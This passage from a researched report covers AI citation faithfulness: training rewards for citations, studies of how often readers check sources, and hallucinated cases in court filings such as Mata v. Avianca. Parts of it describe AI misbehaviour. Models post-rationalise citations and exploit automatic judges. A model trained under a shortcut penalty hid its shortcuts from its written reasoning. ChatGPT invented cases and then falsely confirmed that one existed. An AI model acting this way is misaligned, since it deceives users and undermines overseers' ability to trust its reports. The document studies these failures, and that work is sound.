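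RLVR might also have taught the agents to rely more on what they read. The planting test couldn't show that, because it tests only which citations the agents choose.

### Paying for the citation itself

The obvious remedy is to include citations in the reward. In 2024, Huang, Wu and colleagues rewarded a model for citation recall and precision as well as for correct answers. This encourages support that a reader can check, but it also rewards citations that the automatic judge wrongly accepts. Gao's team ran into the judge's mistakes when they only used such a score to choose among finished answers, and a model trained for a high score could exploit them more thoroughly.

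Support rewards also reinforce post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then finds a passage that agrees. The model gets the same reward as if it had taken its answer from the passage. Training could therefore improve a model's citations just by making it better at matching passages to answers it already has.

SelfCite, a method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to rewarding use. It computes how probable a statement is with and without the cited text. For a statement *s*, a context *C* and the cited part *E*, the two scores are

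necessity = log p(*s* | *C*) − log p(*s* | *C* without *E*)

sufficiency = log p(*s* | *E*) − log p(*s* | *C*)

Necessity is a leave-one-out score for all the cited text together, while sufficiency is high if the cited text alone keeps the statement likely. The reward is their sum, which simplifies to

reward = log p(*s* | *E*) − log p(*s* | *C* without *E*)

The model supplies these probabilities itself, so the method needs no human raters or separate judge. Chuang's team used the reward to choose among several possible citations and to train a model to prefer the better ones. This raised a combined score for citation recall and precision by up to 5.3 points on a benchmark of long documents. But that benchmark measures support, so the gain doesn't show that the citations became more faithful.

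The invented probabilities for the lighthouse that opened in 1874 show what the reward favours.

| What the model cites | Only passage 1 gives the year | Both passages give the year | Passage 1 gives the year, but the model already knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Passage 2 | −2.08 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Both | 2.08 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| Neither | −2.08 | −2.10 | −0.05 |

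The reward works well when passage 1 is the only source of the year, because citing the wrong passage lowers the reward by over four points. However, adding the useless passage 2 to a correct citation doesn't lower it, so a developer has to limit the length of citations in some other way. When both passages give the year, citing both gets a far higher reward than citing either one, although one would be enough for a reader.

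When the model already knows the year, all four choices earn almost the same reward. Citing passage 1 still earns slightly more than citing nothing, so the model doesn't learn to leave the citation out when it answers from memory. Abbas's comparison of detectors points to the same weakness, since necessity and sufficiency were both poor at identifying claims the model made from memory.

Khan and Bhuyan propose turning their planting test into a training penalty, though they haven't trained a model with it. During training, software would copy words from the model's answer into an uncited passage, run the model again and lower the reward if the citation moved to that passage. This would directly discourage citing a passage for a few matching words. But it would never penalize a model that answers from memory and reliably cites the best supporting passage. If the planted words always came at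 the end of a passage, as in the experiment, a model might also simply learn to ignore the ends of passages.

Training against a test can also make the test less informative, because the model may learn to pass it without losing the underlying fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar case, in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who trained a model with the planting penalty would therefore need to check its citations with a different test, such as changing the facts in the passages.

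## How readers use citations

When people vote between two AI answers, they tend to favour the one with more citations, even if some are irrelevant. Voters may not notice the irrelevant ones, since studies suggest that readers rarely open the links.

### How often people check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that showed a web page's address when a participant held the mouse over it, and the researchers counted doing so as a check. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once.

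A link's address shows readers which site it leads to, but not whether the page supports the claim. Some of the checks may also have been accidental. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one. Five citations may interest readers more, but readers are also more likely to move the mouse over one of them by accident.

People seem to check even less in their own searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed March 2025 browsing records shared by 900 US adults. Google showed an AI summary for 12,593 of their searches, and they clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

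The 1% figure probably misses some clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, describes the method in more detail. The researchers repeated the searches in April to collect the summaries, saved at most three links from each, and counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched one of those links. Summaries could have changed by then, and many cite more than three sources. On a phone, Google may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". Many of the searches also gave people little reason to check anything.

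People asked to judge an answer's accuracy don't necessarily open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. Hover and click rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. The students still usually rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

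Counting clicks on citations also misses people who check an answer elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. On all six questions, 82 people visited at least one website that wasn't an AI tool, while 63 people never visited one. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. The setting favoured checking, since participants had a web search button beside the chatbot and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

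People's own accounts suggest more checking than the browsing data does. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. The survey is consistent with the browsing data, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they sometimes verify.

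| | What counted as checking | Situation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Holding the mouse over a citation | Rating answers to one's own questions | 9.8% of answers; 42% of people at least once |
| Pew Research Center | Opening one of up to three links | Ordinary Google searches | 1% of visits |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Hovering or clicking | Students judging accuracy | At most about 22% and 12% |
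| Yazan and colleagues | Visiting any non-AI website | Hard questions with a bonus for accuracy | 68% of people at least once; 41% for every question |
| Warren and colleagues | Saying that one verifies answers | Survey of chatbot users | 96% of people at least sometimes |

These rates measure different things, so they can't be ranked or averaged. Ding's two figures describe the same behaviour, but one is a share of answers and the other a share of people. Hovering over a citation takes almost no effort, whereas clicking it means leaving the answer. Participants in an experiment are also paid to concentrate, while Pew's panel was behaving as usual. Still, in all three studies that measured whether people checked answers against the cited sources, they left most answers unchecked. Even people with a professional duty to check don't always do so. Many peer reviewers don't check references thoroughly,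 and some lawyers have filed invented cases without looking them up.

### What citations do to trust

On Ding's scale from 1 to 10, people's average trust rating was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation, and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant.

Some participants saw links that the software had picked at random from other people's questions. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and education, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and random ones by about 0.13. Ding and his co-authors report that even random citations increased trust, but the ratings varied so widely that a difference of 0.13 could easily be chance. They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

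*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence from a larger experiment, in which 4,927 US adults saw answers taken from Google's AI Overviews to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. People trusted the answers more, and were more willing to share them with a friend, when the answers came with reference links. It made no difference to either measure whether the links were valid or were invented, broken or otherwise invalid, as one would expect if few people opened them.

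People who checked citations in Ding's experiment trusted the answers less. The researchers think doubt leads people to check, which is plausible, but a disappointing source could also cause doubt. After people had checked a random link, their ratings of the next few answers didn't fall. Readers may see a bad citation as a problem with one answer and not as a warning about the chatbot, though there were only 193 checks to analyse.

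These are all measures of what people say. A trust rating has no consequences for the person who gives it, and willingness to share is only an intention. A more informative test is to give people some wrong answers and count how many they accept. Stated trust predicts this to some extent. In Yazan's experiment, people who reported more trust in chatbots were more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. But acceptance can also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used emojis and friendly phrases than when it was neutral.

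### Documents, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of helping people check AI answers. They took three news articles about endangered animals and had a language model extract five facts from each, such as where the study took place and what it found. They then replaced some of the facts with plausible mistakes, so that on average 30% of the answers a participant saw were wrong. One mistake placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

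The 162 participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. A third of them had the whole article, another third had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the rest had only an explanation from a language model.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
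| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Irons and her co-authors give the detection rates only in a chart, but they follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures. A person judges correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Right answers that people accept count equally towards accuracy and acceptance, so the difference between the two figures comes entirely from the 30% of answers that were wrong. If *d* is the share of wrong answers caught, then

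accuracy − acceptance = 0.3*d* − 0.3(1 − *d*)

*d* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

For the whole article, this gives 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.6, or about 74%.

Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, with no statistically significant differences, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. Those given an explanation accepted nearly every right answer but also most of the wrong ones. Those given passages caught about twice as many errors, partly because they rejected more answers overall, including about 16% of the right ones. The passages were clearly more useful for someone whose job is to catch errors, and they took less time than the whole article.

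The passages worked well even though the software had chosen them for their similarity to the answer, as a post-rationalising model might. Nothing in the articles supported the wrong answers, so people had a chance to notice the mismatch even in the closest paragraphs. A passage that seemed to support a wrong answer would have been a harder test.

The experiment also put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that model to justify the answer. It still sometimes objected to a wrong answer. A model instructed to look for mistakes would probably have helped more, so the result is better evidence about the danger of persuasive justifications than about the value of automated checking.

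Participants rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the articles or passages, but their trust in the AI that had supplied the answers rose. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more answers, with a correlation of 0.57. A survey that asked only whether people trusted the explanations would have missed the problem.

Shorter evidence may work less well for complicated answers. When the answer was a list or a summary, people judged it more accurately with the whole article than with an explanation. They also did somewhat better with the article than with the passages, although that difference could be due to chance. The participants were members of the public reading popular science. The researchers excluded people who had mostly ignored the material, so the detection rates describe readers who look at the evidence, which most readers of AI answers don't do.

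### Highlights that make wrong answers look right

Highlighting can speed up checking by showing people where to look. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in a question and use matching colours wherever those facts appeared in the answer. They showed 63 students answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with a limit of two minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, while others saw the same kind of answers with the highlights removed.

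| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students worked about a quarter faster with highlights and recognised more right answers, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. The highlights showed that the model had used facts from the question, but not that it had reasoned from them correctly.

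Nguyen's team point out that models are usually right, so highlights should still improve people's overall accuracy in judging answers. On their figures, this holds when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. With highlights, people would judge about 815 answers correctly instead of 782, but they would accept 45 wrong answers instead of 28. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Students' accuracy varied a lot, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

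These highlights pointed to facts in the question, not to a retrieved document, so citation highlights may work differently. Highlighting a sentence in a source could at least help a reader notice a contradiction.

### Labels for confidence and sources

Warren and her co-authors also tested simpler cues that don't require the reader to check anything. They showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong drug answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Depending on the group, the screenshot had a confidence label, a confidence percentage, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or none of these.

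People were poor at recognising wrong answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. Showing high confidence made about as much difference. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, it raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77, whether or not the answer was right.

People who saw source icons gave slightly higher accuracy ratings than most other groups, but the differences weren't significant. The icons were part of a screenshot and couldn't be opened, so the experiment can't show whether real links would have helped people who used them. The confidence cues were equally common on right and wrong answers, so they couldn't have helped people tell the two apart. A well-calibrated label, which would show high confidence mostly when the answer is right, might help.

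The type of indicator no longer affected trust once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. This is only slightly reassuring, because outside an experiment nobody usually tells the reader whether an answer is correct.

Confidence cues may also lower trust overall. When Li and Aral coloured text by how confident the AI was, people trusted the answer less and were less willing to share it, even where the colour signalled high confidence. Perhaps any marking reminds readers that the answer could be wrong. That may be useful, but general suspicion doesn't help them decide which sentence to check.

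### When rare checking is enough

If many people read the same answer, a few careful readers could in principle protect the rest. Suppose that *n* people see an error. Each checks the citation with probability *c*, notices the error with probability *d* after checking, and reports it with probability *r* after noticing. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

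1 − (1 − *cdr*)ⁿ

Let *c* be 1%, the rate at which Pew's panel clicked links in summaries, and *d* be 74%, the detection rate for people who had the whole article in the CSIRO experiment. Both values are generous, because some people who click a link won't compare it with the claim, and ordinary readers may look less carefully than paid participants.

| People who see the error | Chance of a report if everyone who notices reports it | Chance if one in ten who notice reports it |
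|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 52% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.9% |

Rare checking can therefore be enough for a summary that thousands of people see, if readers can easily report errors and someone corrects them. It offers almost no protection for a chatbot answer that only one person sees. Even for a popular summary, the first report would come from about the 135th reader on average if everyone who noticed the error reported it, and from about the 1,350th if one in ten did. That delay may be acceptable for a wrong film date, but not for a wrong drug dose.

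The calculation also assumes that readers don't all miss the same errors. Suppose instead that anyone who checks would spot 74% of errors, but nobody would spot the other 26%. The average detection rate is the same, but the chance of catching an error can't exceed 74%, however many people read the answer. A cited page that repeats a false story could easily fool everyone. In Yazan's experiment, visiting more ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions for which search results often conflict.

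Citations can help expose errors even if only a few readers check them. If 1% of readers check everything and the rest check nothing, an error shown to 1,000 randomly chosen people will still reach about ten who check. This doesn't work when the readers who check ask different questions from those who don't. Yazan's participants were also no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, so we can't rely on readers to check the answers that most need it.

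An organisation can learn more from a small number of checks if it chooses the answers at random itself. If 5% of an assistant's citations are bad and a checker catches 74% of the bad ones examined, checking a random sample of 100 citations has about a 98% chance of finding at least one. A benefits office could use such a sample to learn, with little work, that its assistant makes these mistakes and roughly how often. The other bad citations would still reach claimants, so the office would have to check every answer in cases where a single mistake could leave someone without their income.

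## Invented and misdescribed cases in court filings

Checking citations should catch errors at least as reliably in court filings as anywhere else, because lawyers are responsible for every citation they file, while most readers of AI answers can choose whether to check. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The other side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and cases are easy to look up. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter. The subscription databases Westlaw and LexisNexis cover such decisions, and the free site CourtListener has many of them.

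### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) describes what happened next.

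Schwartz practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and "the chatbot complied by making them up", in Castel's words.

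Schwartz wasn't admitted to that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style and looked at none of the cases. They filed it on 1 March, and it took almost three months for the truth to come out:

- On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and that the few they had found didn't support Mata's argument.
- On 11 and 12 April, after his own search had failed, Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions.
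- On 25 April, LoDuca filed a sworn statement that Schwartz had written. The attached decisions included six that ChatGPT had invented, mostly as excerpts.
- On 4 May, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he shouldn't be punished.
- On 25 May, Schwartz admitted that the cases had come from ChatGPT.

Reading the invented opinions exposed their flaws. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* named real judges, but it began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cited itself as precedent. The invented opinions' citation numbers belonged to unrelated decisions. Of the real cases in the brief, only one fully supported the point it was cited for.

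Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The reply was worthless as a check because it came from the same model that had invented the case.

Schwartz's first sworn statement implied that he had asked this before the filings and that the reply had misled him. In his second, he said he had asked it after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel took the changing story as evidence of bad faith. Schwartz had also made a proper check by looking for *Varghese* himself, but when he couldn't find it, he told himself that it might be unpublished or hard to access.

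Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge named as the author of an invented opinion. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem in March.

He also attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and LexisNexis both initially loaded the opinion's text, with working links, into the databases that lawyers use to check citations. Within days they replaced the text with an image. By June 2026 only one other court had cited the case, in an order disciplining a lawyer.

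### Four later failures

In November 2026, a senior prosecutor for England's Crown Prosecution Service was in the news for citing an invented case to the High Court. The guest post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". A lawyer can therefore pick up an invented case without opening a chatbot, but looking up the case name would still expose it.

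A false quotation from a real case can survive that check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example from *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive*, in which the plaintiff attributed a quotation about the "inherent power" of courts to keep order and punish litigants who act in bad faith to the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Chambers v. NASCO*. The quotation isn't in the decision, but it resembles what the decision says, and Castel cited the decision on the same power in *Mata*. A judge who knew the case well might have accepted the quotation without searching for the words.

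If a filing misdescribes a case without quoting it, a checker has no quotation to search for and has to read the opinion to find the error. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defence lawyer wrote that a Pennsylvania court had stressed in *Blackwell v. Eskin* that people suing for defamation must show exactly what was said and where it came from. *Blackwell* is a real defamation case, but it doesn't discuss that requirement.

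Errors can also survive a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware. The defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal rules. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief without checking its citations, and filed a new version. The quotation marks were gone, but the false descriptions of the cases remained. Removing the quotation marks made the errors harder to find, because a search for the quoted words would no longer expose them.

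### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the US cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Most of the others involved judges, prosecutors or expert witnesses.

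Charlotin uses four main categories: fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented material, and outdated advice, such as reliance on an overturned case. One filing can fall into several. In *Tolbert v. State*, a Georgia appeal, he recorded false quotations, a misrepresented case and an overturned one, but no invented case.

The database normally includes a decision only if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, whether or not it imposes a penalty. For 79% of the US cases involving lawyers, the database lists the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified".

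Sometimes it isn't clear that AI was responsible. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two invented cases in a brief whose author denied using generative AI to write the part that cited them. The court didn't establish where the cases came from, but Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a different tracker listed *Smith* as an AI incident. In *Gharavi v. Google*, which Charlotin does list, a lawyer had taken a non-existent case from a Bloomberg Law report, and the judge declined to punish anyone.

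The list has grown steadily. The earliest count below comes from MPR News (2025), and the June figure comes from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The January date is the date of the newest case in a saved copy of the database.

| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | |
| 26 January 2026 | 979 | 3.9 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 4.4 |
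| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Some of the additions are older cases that Charlotin found later, so the last column isn't exactly the rate at which new cases occurred.

We can't calculate an error rate from these figures because we don't know how many filings people prepared with AI or how many of those contained bad citations. The database includes a bad citation only if someone caught it and a court wrote about it. Courts also don't always investigate. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court warned a litigant without establishing whether the brief contained hallucinations, and Charlotin's checking software found at least two.

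The database probably also understates some kinds of error more than others. Fabricated cases are easy to catch, which may partly explain why the list has so many.

### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), a Stanford analysis, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases from Charlotin's database in which courts or opponents had blamed a lawyer or paralegal. The cases dated from June 2023 to October 2025 and involved 129 firms and government offices. Half of these were solo practices, 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two were firms with more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

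Only 34 of the cases named an AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's AI tools in six, and LexisNexis's in three.

These figures don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless, because small practices make up much of the American legal profession and Pfefferkorn had no count of the filings each kind of firm makes. But small firms have fewer people to check a brief, and some have poor research tools. Schwartz's firm subscribed to neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis. Large firms may also catch more of their mistakes before filing, so fewer would end up in the database even if large firms used AI just as much.

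### Research tools sold to lawyers

Legal publishers responded to such cases by promoting tools that retrieve real documents before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". At least one lawyer cited that promise in court to explain a mistake and was later fined $3,500, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

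In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions registered in advance. They counted an answer as correct if it was relevant and contained nothing false. They then classed a correct answer as grounded if it cited valid legal sources for its key claims, ungrounded if it cited nothing for them, and misgrounded if the cited source didn't support them or didn't apply. For example, the answer "the Constitution protects same-sex marriage" is correct, but it is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

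A response counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was ungrounded or gave no useful answer.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But many of their mistakes were serious, and some reversed the meaning of the source. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, which had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described an earlier ruling as good law and cited the case that overturned it. It also offered a real opinion by someone else when asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. The links in such answers may all work, so LexisNexis's slogan could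 be literally true and still be little help to a lawyer.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for judging all legal answers by whether the cited authority justifies the claim in the relevant court at the relevant time. This test is stricter than asking whether a reasonable reader would accept the claim with "According to this source" in front of it. A source can say exactly what the answer claims and still fail because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or a higher court has overruled it.

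Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and his co-authors suspect that the tool wrote the answer first and added citations in a second pass, leaving out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, readers got the rule without the link that would have warned them about it.

The rates of 17% and 33% apply to whole answers, not individual citations. Westlaw's answers had more room for a mistake because they averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The tests date from spring 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the publishers have since released new tools, Protégé and CoCounsel, which the study didn't cover.

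There is little independent evidence on the newer products. Vaquill, which competes with both publishers, notes that Westlaw declined to take part in a 2025 benchmark by the testing company Vals AI and that Lexis withdrew. Errors still occur. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found mistakes in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel (*United States v. Farris*, April 2026), though one brief can't show how often this happens.

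### Newer models and automatic checks

Later researchers have mostly tested general models. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT's default model and looked up more than 8,000 case citations in the results. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it matched no real case or gave the wrong case name. The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous than those GPT-3.5 cited. A lawyer using them therefore has more citations to check and is less likely to recognise the cases.

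The same researchers tested models as checkers on 1,300 legal excerpts, many with planted errors. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right, was 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

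Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, examined the page-number problem more closely. He took real citations from court opinions and either swapped in a different case or changed only the page. He then gave models the legal passage and the text of the cited case or page, and asked them to judge whether that text supported the claim.

| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Good citations rejected |
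|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 44.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

The models tended to accept a page because it was on the same subject as the claim, much as the entailment classifiers did in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues. Some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim anyway, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 88% of the time, but that can't account for most of the misses. A model that catches nearly every substituted case may still miss the kind of error in *Jakes v. Youngblood*, where the cited case is real and on the right subject.

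### Penalties and filing rules

Courts have punished lawyers in very different ways. Vaquill found a dollar amount for 158 of the US cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. These amounts include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. The largest was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the lawyers had deleted invented cases from a filing but kept the legal claims that rested on them. The court called this a coverup. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases, or 20%. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

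Several courts have said that honesty would have reduced the penalty. A magistrate judge in Delaware fined two lawyers $3,000 but spared a third, who took responsibility for the brief even though he said he had received it at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. In the cases Charlotin listed for January 2026, most people representing themselves got a warning or no penalty.

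Some courts have also added rules. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The wording covers invented cases, but a careless lawyer could read "accurately cited" as referring only to names and numbers. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for AI but rejected it. Rule 11 already makes lawyers responsible for their filings, so a new certificate is mainly a reminder.

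Requiring filers to supply their sources would do more, because the judge and the other side could read them immediately. A few courts have ordered something like this in individual cases. In *Thornton v. Flathead County*, a federal court in Montana told a litigant to file a paper copy of every authority cited. A court in Ohio warned that it would disregard case citations that lacked page numbers. In *Parker v. Labat*, a judge in Georgia instead made a lawyer swear with every filing that he had personally checked all its citations and quotations.

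Requiring lawyers to file copies of the decisions they cite doesn't guarantee that the decisions are real. In *Mata*, the lawyers complied by filing text that ChatGPT had invented. A link to the decision in an independent database would be much harder to fake. It would also save the reader from having to search for the decision, though it wouldn't show that the decision supports the argument.

### Whether penalties have worked

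After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) hoped the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, a hope he later called naive. The number of US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and reached 361 by 10 October 2026.

Part of this rise comes from wider use of AI. In a survey that Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites, the share of law firms' summer associates who used AI at work went from 80% to 96% in a year. Opponents and judges also know what to look for now. The number of cases that reach the database is roughly

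cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a bad citation × chance that a court catches and reports it

If cases continue at the pace of the first nine months, 2026 will end with about 466 involving lawyers, 2.25 times as many as 2025. Suppose the number of AI-assisted filings rose by half and courts became 50% more likely to catch and report an error. The count would then rise 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times even if the share of those filings with a bad citation stayed the same. If those two changes were large enough to multiply the count by 4.5, but it rose only 2.25 times, the share would have halved. Nobody has measured either change, so the rising count doesn't rule out that lawyers have become more careful.

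Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves gives a somewhat better test of whether penalties work, because lawyers face much heavier ones. If these penalties worked well, lawyers' share of the cases should shrink. In Pfefferkorn's figures for October 2025, lawyers accounted for 114 of 274 US cases (42%). A year later they accounted for 587 of 1,472 (40%). This small drop gives no sign of a strong effect, but lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other people, which would hide an effect.

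One reason may be that a fine can only deter someone who knows about the risk. In September 2026 New Mexico's Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 over a murder appeal. He had given ChatGPT a trial transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", and filed a brief with testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. He said he hadn't understood how far AI could invent facts, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* (2026). One of the judges told him the problem was in the news "every single day". Even personal experience doesn't always help, since five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample were involved in more than one case.

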